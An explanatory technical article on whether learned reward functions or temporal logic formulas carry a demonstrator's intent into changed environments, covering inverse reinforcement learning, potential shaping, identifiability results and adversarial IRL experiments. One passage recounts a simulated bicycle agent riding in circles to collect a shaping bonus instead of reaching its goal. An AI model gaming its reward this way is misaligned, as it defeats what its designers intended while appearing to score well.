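# Transferring inferred intent to new environments: temporal logic formulas and learned reward functions

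## What does it mean to carry an inferred intent into a new environment?

In learning from demonstration, a machine watches someone perform a task and then performs it itself. Some methods copy the demonstrator's actions, while others try to infer what the demonstrator wanted, record it in a formal language, and let the machine choose its own actions to achieve it. One such record is a reward function, which assigns a number to every step, with higher totals meaning better behaviour. Another is a temporal formula, a statement such as "avoid lava until you reach the charger" that a whole run either satisfies or violates.

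A record of inferred intent matters most when the surroundings change. A household robot that learned from its owner in one flat will have to cope with moved furniture, a worn wheel or a different flat, and nobody wants to repeat every demonstration. Researchers have claimed that both reward functions and temporal logic formulas can carry over to new environments. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their argument that the reward function, rather than the rule that picks the actions, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, argued instead that reward values often need to change when the environment does, so designers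 should state the task in a temporal logic first.

### Environments, policies and rewards

Both groups model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. An MDP usually also includes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so nothing earlier in the run can affect it.

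*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that moves north, south, east or west on a small grid of coloured tiles. Red tiles are lava and yellow tiles are chargers. The state is the tile under the robot, and a designer might choose a reward of 1 for a charger and −10 for lava.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. To compare policies one needs a single score per run, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

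G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a charger reward received after a delay of ten steps adds only about 0.35 to the return. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return. If the dynamics are known, a planner can compute such a policy. Otherwise, the machine can look for one by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning.

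### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of the states a demonstrator passed through and the actions they took there. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a set of demonstrations and looks for a reward function that the demonstrator could have been trying to maximize.

Transfer is difficult because many reward functions fit the same demonstration. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change the optimal policy. But as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, other differences do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. A new environment may well put the robot in those states.

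Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the assumption on which much later work rests. The demonstrator need not be perfect, but better runs are exponentially more likely:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

In this formula, ξ is a run, R(ξ) is its total reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two runs with equal reward are equally likely. A run that scores 2 points more than another is about 7.4 times as likely, since e² ≈ 7.4. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the demonstrations on the chosen features, so it adds only the preferences that the data require.

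The algorithm then learns in a loop. It guesses a weight for each feature of a state (lava, charger, and so on), computes how often each feature would turn up in runs under those weights, and compares the result with the demonstrations. If the demonstrator visits chargers more often than the model predicts, the weight on chargers goes up. The loop stops when the two sets of counts agree. Computing the predicted counts requires the dynamics, because the algorithm has to work out where actions lead.

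Ziebart and colleagues learned a reward function from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The reward depended on features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, not on particular streets. They assumed that the weights on these features did not depend on the destination, so they could learn a single set from trips that ended in different places. A learned reward can therefore be fairly abstract, and not every one is a list of numbers tied to map coordinates.

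The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If the exponential is just multiplied by the transition probabilities, the model treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose for a small penalty, so it can predict that the agent will take the shortcut. Maximum causal entropy fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them.

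### Stating the task as a temporal formula

A temporal formula starts from atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts about a state. The lava task needs two: *lava* (the robot is on a lava tile) and *charger* (the robot is on a charging tile). Three operators then connect these facts over time:

- "Always not lava" holds if the robot never touches lava at any point in the run.
- "Eventually charger" holds if the robot reaches a charger at some point.
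- "Not lava until charger" holds if the robot reaches a charger at some point and touches no lava before then.

The last of these expresses the task. It is slightly weaker than the first two joined by "and", because it allows the robot to walk into lava after charging. Whoever writes or infers a formula has to decide such details, and demonstrations that all end at the charger don't show whether the robot may enter lava afterward.

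Linear temporal logic, the best-known logic of this kind, dates to Pnueli's work in 1977. Its basic temporal operators are "until" and "next" (the following step), and "eventually" and "always" are defined using "until". *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow many different formulas, defines "eventually charger" as "true until charger" and "always not lava" as "not eventually lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead use operators that look backwards ("historically", "once", "since"), which suit a run that has already finished. To infer a formula, they search a pool of candidates for one that the demonstrator satisfies far more often than random actions would. A formula that every run satisfies scores zero, because random actions satisfy it just as often.

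The formula "not lava until charger" does not specify which tiles are lava. The labelling function does this by giving, for each state of a particular environment, the set of propositions that are true there. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors. On a real robot, these might be a camera and an image classifier. Specifying what a proposition refers to in a given environment is called grounding, and it may have to be redone in a new house.

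A planner still cannot act on the formula directly, because a formula judges whole runs while a policy picks one action at a time. The standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine with a finite number of states that tracks progress. For the lava task three states are enough:

| Automaton state | Label of the tile just entered | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
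| Under way | Neither lava nor charger | Under way |
| Under way | Charger | Done |
| Under way | Lava, no charger | Failed |
| Done or failed | Anything | No change |

The planner then works with pairs, each made of an environment state and an automaton state. At each step, as *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes, the robot acts, the environment moves to a new state according to its dynamics, and the automaton reads that state's label and moves too. The result is an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP. With a three-state automaton, a grid of 100 tiles gives 300 pairs, and the planner looks for the policy most likely to reach a pair marked "done". Tasks that never finish, such as "always eventually return to the charger", need a different acceptance rule, which requires the run to pass through certain automaton states infinitely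 often. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds on the same product.

The automaton adds memory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues include a second rule in their grid, which requires a robot that has stepped in water to dry off on a brown tile before it charges. Whether charging is acceptable depends on what happened earlier, so a reward that depends only on the current tile and the next one can't express the rule. Putting the robot's whole history into the state would solve this, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the history. The automaton avoids that growth by keeping only the few facts that the task requires.

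A reward machine joins this memory to numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton that reads propositions, moves between states and outputs rewards. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from its first state to a second when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. Breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward. This reward depends on history if we look only at the environment state, but it is Markov over pairs of environment state and machine state. A machine with one state can represent any Markov reward, but no reward machine can count visits without limit, because it has finitely many states.

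The lava automaton becomes a reward machine if it gives a reward of 1 on entering "done" and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula. With discounting, it also depends on how soon the agent reaches "done". At γ = 0.9, a safe route that reaches "done" after 20 steps has an expected return of about 0.12, while a shortcut that reaches it after 2 steps but ends in lava half the time has an expected return of about 0.41. An agent that maximises the discounted return therefore takes the shortcut, even though the safe route is more likely to satisfy the formula.

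### Three ways an environment can change

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has learned from its owner to get back to its charging dock without crossing the wet bathroom floor.

The new environment may have different dynamics. For example, a robot's wheel may wear down, so that the command "forward" now sends it a little to the left. The rooms and their contents are unchanged, but the same actions lead to different states. Some learned rewards yield the right behaviour only under the dynamics they were learned from. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call these rewards entangled.

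The owner might instead move the dock from the hall to the kitchen, which changes the layout. The home still contains the same kinds of things, but in different places, so the labelling function has to change. If furniture now blocks a doorway, some transition probabilities change too, so the boundary between layout and dynamics is not sharp. Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze between training and testing and treated this as a change of dynamics. That is correct in an MDP, where a wall is only a set of moves that fail.

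Finally, the set of objects can change. Suppose the owner gets a dog and puts a full water bowl on the floor. The model now needs states that record where the bowl is and whether it has tipped over. The old formula has no proposition for a bowl and the old reward has no weight for one, so someone has to decide whether a spilled bowl counts as a wet floor.

### Reusing the objective or reusing the policy

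Littman and colleagues compare this arrangement to programming, with the MDP as the input, the reward function as the program, and the policy as the output. They want one program that works on every input. The comparison also helps separate two kinds of transfer.

In objective transfer, the machine takes the inferred formula or reward into the new environment and plans or trains a new policy there. Fu and colleagues tested this by learning a reward in one environment and then using it to train a new policy in another. The second round of training can be long and may involve a lot of trial and error in the new environment.

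In zero-shot execution, the agent has to act on a new task or in a new environment with the policy it already has. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this setting zero-shot policy transfer, and *Explore-Go* (2024) specifies that it allows no fine-tuning or adaptation period. The new tasks may differ from the training tasks in their reward, their dynamics or what the agent sees.

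A claim of "zero-shot" transfer means little unless it specifies whether the robot went without new demonstrations, more training, or both. A formula that works in a new house without new demonstrations can be called zero-shot even if the robot retrained for a week. The two kinds of transfer also fail for different reasons. When objective transfer goes badly, either the objective was wrong or the new training did not find a good policy for it. To tell these apart, Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on the true reward in the new environment, which shows what a correct objective would have achieved with the same training method.

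### Copying as the baseline

The simplest alternative to inferring an objective is to copy the demonstrator's behaviour, which works well as long as the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues compared their reward-learning method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies behaviour by training a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Each method got 50 demonstrations on each of four simulated control tasks, and the difference in performance was negligible.

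A copied policy, however, was computed for the old environment and does not record what its actions were for. In the maze experiment, the demonstrations went around a wall on the left. When the experimenters moved the opening to the right, the copied policy kept heading for the left side, which was now blocked. They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The GAIL policy had been close to optimal on the intact ant. On the damaged one it did not move forward and scored −58.8, while a new policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5 with the same body. The task was still possible, but it required a gait that no demonstration contained.

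## Why does a learned reward depend on the environment it was learned in?

A learned reward can fail in a new environment, just as a copied policy does. In the maze experiment, Fu and colleagues also learned rewards that could depend on both state and action, then trained new policies on those rewards after moving the opening. The rewards still favoured the old, blocked path. The explanation starts with a 1999 theorem about changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

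### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but the bonuses can backfire. In a 1998 case quoted by Klassen (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the bonus on every lap.

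Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any Φ the designer chooses. The cyclist no longer gains by circling, because it loses as much reward moving away from the goal as it gets moving towards it.

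To see why, add up the extra terms over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. All runs from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

The same holds for single actions. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Klassen goes through the proof that shaping turns Q\*(s, a) into Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, so shaping changes neither the best action nor the differences in value between actions.

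Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any other transformation of the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make a suboptimal policy look optimal.

This helps a designer, but it is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward. A demonstrator who maximises R acts identically to one who maximises the shaped reward R′, so no number of demonstrations will show which reward was the real one. Noisy demonstrators don't help, because in the maximum entropy model only differences in reward between runs matter, and shaping changes the total reward of all runs from the same start by the same amount.

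### The advantage function as a learned reward

One choice of potential matters more than the others. Let V\*(s) be the optimal value of a state, meaning the highest expected return available from it, and set Φ = V\*. As Klassen notes, the optimal value in the shaped task is then zero in every state. The shaped reward for an action, averaged over where the action may lead, equals

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

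This reward is the advantage function. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, by exactly the amount of return lost by taking that action. An agent trained on it can find the best action from the immediate reward alone, because the reward already includes the results of planning with the training environment's dynamics.

Nothing in the demonstrations rules the advantage function out, and a learning algorithm can end up with it. Fu and colleagues describe how this happens in an adversarial method that, like GAIL, trains a policy against a classifier. The classifier contains a learned score f(s, a) and computes the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

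D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Training ends when the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier can only answer one half. That requires exp f(s, a) = π(a|s), so the score ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. For a demonstrator who is optimal in the maximum entropy sense, this logarithm is the advantage function, in a version that allows for some randomness in the choice of action.

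This works well as an imitation method, but the resulting reward is "heavily entangled", in the paper's words, because it scores each action by what the optimal policy for the training environment would have done.

Fu and colleagues tested whether a learned reward transfers, using random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. Acting from one particular state gave a reward of 1, and acting from any other state gave 0. When the learned reward could depend on both state and action, the method recovered a shaped advantage function instead of the true reward. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for the learned reward. That policy did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

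### A blocked door

A three-state example shows the mechanism. A robot starts in S, which has two doors. The left door leads directly to the goal G, and the right door leads to a room R whose only exit leads to G. Once in G, the robot stays there and receives a reward of 1 per step. It receives no other reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The goal, G, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Room R is one step away from G, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. From S, going left to G is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right to R is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a good demonstrator goes left. The advantage of going left at S is 9 − 9 = 0, and the advantage of going right is 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. R and G each have only one available action, so its advantage is 0.

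Suppose the learner has recorded these advantages as its reward, and then somebody blocks the left door, so that "left" now leaves the robot in S. The robot trains a new policy in the changed environment. These are the discounted totals for each choice at S:

| Choice at S, repeated as long as the robot is there | True reward, door open | True reward, door blocked | Advantage reward, door open | Advantage reward, door blocked |
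|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 8.1 | 8.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Both rewards favour left when the door is open. When it is blocked, the true reward favours right by a wide margin, but the advantage reward still favours left. A robot following the advantage reward pushes against the blocked door forever, for a total reward of 0, because going right would bring a penalty of 0.9. Pushing remains the better choice at every later step, because discounting makes a delayed penalty smaller.

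More training would not help, because the robot has found the best policy for the reward it was given. The −0.9 penalized a detour when a shorter route existed, but that route is gone in the new environment.

Now give the robot a reward that mentions only the goal: 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. It replans with the new dynamics, finds that left leads nowhere, and goes right for a return of 8.1. The formula "eventually G" leads to the same choice. A robot that always pushes left satisfies it with probability 0, and one that goes right satisfies it with probability 1. (The formula also accepts a robot that pushes the door ten times before going right, since it sets no deadline. Discounting removes that slack.)

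Whether an objective transfers depends on whether it describes the goal or grades the actions that used to lead there. Rewards and formulas can each do either. The goal-only reward did as well as the formula, and a formula can fail in the same way the advantage did. If the vocabulary includes a proposition for the action taken, then "always, if in S, go left" is true of every good demonstration with the door open, and a robot that obeys it will push the door forever once it is blocked. Whether a learner would infer that formula depends on its vocabulary and its search.

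The shaped reward would still work with the door blocked if the learner had stored it in full, with the potential of whatever state the robot actually reaches. Each push against the blocked door would then give a reward of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, for a discounted total of −9 over an endless run, while going right would give a total of only −0.9. The robot would go right, as the 1999 theorem guarantees for every MDP, including the one with the blocked door. The problem arises when the reward is a function of state and action only, because the learner then has to assume a next state and uses the one that followed during training. Fu and colleagues state the problem for shaped rewards in general, but their example has exactly this form.

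### What one environment leaves open

The advantage function is one bad reward among many that fit the data. Two groups have worked out how large the whole set of such rewards is, assuming unlimited data.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a change in economic policy alters the decision rules people follow, so a model fitted to the old rules will predict poorly. Likewise, predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the actual rewards, because a different reward can fit the behaviour seen in the old environment and still give wrong predictions in the new one.

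Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, so it takes better actions more often but never rules one out. Suppose an observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy π exactly. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes π the optimal policy and v the value function. E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the next states that action a may lead to. The observer can choose v freely and will always find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

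Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. In the door example, there are four state-action pairs, and the policy provides only one number, how strongly the demonstrator prefers left to right at S, so three remain undetermined.

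If v is zero everywhere, the reward becomes λ log π(a|s), which is the same quantity the adversarial classifier produced (with λ = 1). The dynamics drop out of the formula, so this reward makes the old policy optimal in any environment with the same states and actions. Retraining on it reproduces the demonstrator's policy, but more slowly than copying the policy directly.

In the door example with λ = 1, the demonstrator goes left about 71% of the time. A robot retrained on the log-policy reward, with the same entropy bonus, will also try the left door, which is now blocked, about 71% of the time, and will get out fairly soon by chance. With λ = 0.1, the demonstrator goes left much more consistently, and the retrained robot will choose the right-hand door only about once in 8,000 tries.

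*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows the reward to depend on the next state too. A shaped reward stored in full then still induces the same behaviour as the original when the dynamics change, but the dependence on the next state introduces a different ambiguity. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another can leave behaviour unchanged. For outcomes that never happen, the reward can be anything. The paper calls this S′-redistribution, and proves that a noisily rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

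When the door is open, the robot never stays in S after pushing left, so a learned reward could assign 5 or −5 to that event and fit the demonstrations equally well. Once the door is blocked, the event happens at every push. A reward of 5 then makes the robot stay in S for a return of 50, while a reward of −5 makes it leave at once.

The problem can arise even when every outcome is possible in training. Suppose a door sticks half the time in training. A learned reward of −10 for getting through and +10 for getting stuck averages to 0, which matches the true reward for that step. If rust later makes the door stick nine times out of ten, the average rises to 8, and the robot earns a large bonus for trying a door that rarely opens.

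Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any target values for the state-action pairs where the dynamics differ, there is a reward that fits all the behaviour in the first environment and also matches the targets in the second. It matches them exactly when averaged over next states. The proof uses two linear equations for each of these pairs, one fixing the average under the first environment's transition probabilities and one under the second's. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. If the dynamics differ in enough places, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment.

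The theorem holds however small the change in dynamics is, but smaller changes require more extreme rewards. If the sticking rate rises only from 50% to 51%, producing an average reward of 8 requires rewards of −400 and +400. A learner that prefers small or smooth rewards is unlikely to choose those. The theorem shows that a disastrous reward is always among the candidates, but not how often a given algorithm would pick it.

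It also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution disappears if the reward may depend only on state and action. Shaping is then the remaining danger, because a state-action reward can include shaping from any potential when actions have deterministic outcomes. The advantages in the door example are a reward of this kind.

Even more rewards fit the behavior of demonstrators who never make mistakes. Their choices show which actions are best but not by how much, so the penalty for going right could be 0.9 or 900. A perfect demonstrator at S also never enters R, so a reward of 1 in G and −100 in R fits every run. After the door is blocked, that reward makes the route through R worth −81.9, and the robot stays where it is. This reward doesn't depend on actions, so a goal-level form is not enough by itself to ensure transfer when the demonstrations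 miss part of the environment.

Other kinds of data narrow the set of possible reward functions but do not reduce it to one. A common kind is people's preferences between two stretches of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a particular pattern of human error, these preferences determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the training environment, but give no information about transitions that cannot occur there, such as pushing the left door and staying put.

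For most kinds of data Skalse and colleagues examined, every reward that fits the data is good enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. A method can therefore pass every test on its training task and still learn a reward that is useless in another environment. These results assume that the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses, which is rarely quite true when the demonstrator is a person.

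To learn a reward that transfers, the learner needs either an extra assumption or data that a single environment does not provide. Fu and colleagues require the reward to depend only on the state, which works under certain conditions on the dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant.

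## When does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward that transfers?

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. AIRL keeps the classifier described above but splits the learned score into a reward term and a term that captures any shaping. The designer can then make the reward term depend only on the state. If the training environment meets certain conditions, the learned reward term equals the true reward plus a constant.

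### Splitting the score

For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, AIRL's score is

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward and h is a learned potential. The classifier uses the same formula as before to convert f into D, the probability that the move came from the demonstrator.

In each round of training, the current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of runs. Logistic regression then adjusts g and h so that the classifier can better tell the demonstrator's moves from the policy's. Next, each of the policy's moves receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on that reward. The improved policy produces the next batch.

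Since D/(1 − D) equals exp f divided by π(a|s), the policy's reward simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The term −log π(a|s) is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Training the policy therefore means solving the same problem that the demonstrator solves under the maximum causal entropy model.

In this loop, the classifier only has to separate the demonstrator from the current policy, so it can forget what it learned about earlier, worse policies. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward also starts out bad, so the reward may guide it poorly. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 rounds and mixed them into the classifier's training data.

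When training succeeds, f equals the advantage function, as in the version without the split. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is

A\*(s, a) = r(s) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V\* is one solution. Fu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the dynamics, every other solution differs from it only by constants. The shaping that would otherwise have been mixed into the reward ends up in h, which the user discards after training.

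### The guarantee and its condition

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that this holds for all dynamics if both rewards depend only on the state, the learned reward produces the optimal policy in the training environment, and that environment satisfies a condition called decomposability.

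The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy have Q-values that differ only by some function of the state, u(s). Putting this into the equation that defines Q gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s)

where r′ is the learned reward and E[u(s′)] is the average of u over the next states. Neither reward mentions the action, so this average has to be the same for every action available in s. If outcomes are deterministic, all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same value of u.

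Decomposability makes these equalities cover the whole environment. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step, and links chain together, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. The condition holds when every state is linked to every other. Then u is constant, and the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant. (A constant is harmless if all runs last equally long. If a run ends when the robot finishes its task, a positive constant gives the robot a reason to dawdle.)

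Theorem 5.2 is the converse. When the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. The proof uses three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, so the best policy always chooses a. A shaped reward could give the same amounts one step earlier, with 1 for choosing a in S and −1 for choosing b, without changing the best policy. But if the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a and lands in B every time.

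The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when outcomes are random. It assumes that all the states reachable from s share one value of u, but only the averages have to match. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three states. The agent never leaves the first or the third, and from the second it moves to each of the three with probability one third. All three states are linked through the second, but if every action has these same odds, the demonstrator's choices don't affect what happens, and any reward on states fits those choices.

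Random transitions do not always prevent AIRL from recovering the true reward. Fu and colleagues also tested the state-only version on the random MDPs described earlier. Requiring equal averages of u across the four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for the 16 values of u. With randomly drawn transition probabilities, normally only a constant u satisfies them all. AIRL recovered the true reward in this test, and a policy computed from it was also optimal under the new transition probabilities.

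### A state that nothing leads back to

The blocked-door example fails the condition even though its outcomes are deterministic. With the door open, the robot leaves S for G or R and never comes back. R and G are linked because S can reach both, but no state leads to S, so S is not linked to any other state.

Solving for g and h shows what goes wrong. Setting f equal to the advantages from the earlier example (and leaving out the small correction for randomness) gives one equation per move:

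| Move in training | Equation |
|---|---|
| S, left to G | g(S) + 0.9h(G) − h(S) = 0 |
| S, right to R | g(S) + 0.9h(R) − h(S) = −0.9 |
| R to G | g(R) + 0.9h(G) − h(R) = 0 |
| G to G | g(G) + 0.9h(G) − h(G) = 0 |

One constant is free, so we can set h(G) to its true value of 10. The last equation gives g(G) = 1. The first two give h(R) = 9, and the third gives g(R) = 0. All of these match the true values. For S, the equations give only g(S) = h(S) − 9. The true solution has h(S) = 9 and g(S) = 0, but h(S) = 11 and g(S) = 2 fit equally well.

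A reward of 2 at S explains the demonstrations because the robot collects it once whichever door it takes. Going left is worth 2 + 9 = 11 and going right is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, a gap of 0.9, the same as under the true reward. When the left door is blocked, pushing it keeps the robot in S, where it collects 2 at every step for a total of 20. Leaving through R is worth only 10.1, so the robot stays at S and never reaches the goal.

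A "wait" action in training would have exposed the error. If the demonstrator could stay in S, S could reach itself as well as R and G, and all three states would be linked. Waiting once and then going left has a true value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than going left at once. This adds a fifth equation, g(S) + 0.9h(S) − h(S) = −0.9, and the only solution is now h(S) = 9 and g(S) = 0. Fu and colleagues also suggest such self-transitions as one way to meet the condition.

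The fifth equation requires a demonstrator who occasionally waits, so that the learner can infer how much worse waiting is. A perfect demonstrator never waits, which shows only that the reward per step is no higher at S than at G. A reward of 0.95 at S would be consistent with this behavior. Under this reward, with the door open, going left is worth 9.95 and waiting forever is worth 9.5. With the door blocked, waiting is still worth 9.5 but going right is worth only 9.05, so the robot stays at S.

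Zhang and colleagues propose replacing decomposability with the condition rank(**P** − I) = n − 1, where n is the number of states, **P** is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. In effect, the environment must have only one part where runs can settle permanently. They argue that real environments will usually satisfy this condition. The blocked-door example satisfies it, since every run settles in G, but the false reward of 2 at S remains. They solve the equations for u with the reward error set to zero, which assumes what they need to prove. Their counterexample to decomposability is still valid, but their condition doesn't guarantee transfer.

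### The maze and the damaged ant

The maze and ant experiments provide the main evidence that AIRL works beyond tiny examples. Besides AIRL and GAIL, Fu and colleagues tested GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that scores whole runs instead of single moves. They trained policies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Two pages that collect published scores, Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*, list these results from the 2017 paper, where each score is a mean over five runs and higher is better:

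| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze with moved opening | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
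| GAIL's policy, copied unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, it did no better than the copied policy. On the ant, the state-only reward produced a new gait: the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. This gait scored only 41% of what the true reward achieved with the same body and training algorithm.

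Making the reward depend only on the state didn't help GAN-GCL, which had learned poorly even in the original environment. The form of the reward can make a difference only if the learner already fits the training behaviour well.

Other groups have rerun AIRL on the same kinds of task. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), AIRL scored 175.5 on the damaged ant with a state-only reward and 46.1 with a state-action reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 432.7, so the state-only version again reached about 41% of that score. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports similar scores for AIRL, 111.7 on the ant and −8.87 in the maze. A variant that learns a weight for each state scored 298.1 on the ant, but its maze score was almost the same.

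*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that reuses old samples to learn faster. This version failed to retrain the damaged ant from its learned reward. In the original test, Fu and colleagues shrank two of the ant's legs. According to the 2020 paper, they also enlarged the other two, which may have made the new gait easier to learn.

The goal did not move in the maze experiment. If it had, a reward that depends only on the robot's coordinates would still have led the robot to the old location.

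### What the state-only restriction costs

A state-only reward cannot represent everything a demonstrator might care about. It can't penalize an action for the energy it uses, and it can't express the rule that a wet robot must dry off before charging unless the state records that the robot is wet. If the true reward depends on such things, Theorem 5.1 does not apply.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also make it harder to copy the demonstrator in the original environment. In Fu and colleagues' tests on standard simulated tasks, AIRL scored 1,839.8 on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811.2. The score fell less on the intact ant (from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3) and only slightly on a swimming robot (from 139.1 to 136.4). A designer who expects the environment to stay the same has little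 reason to use a state-only reward.

### Learning a reward that can train a new policy

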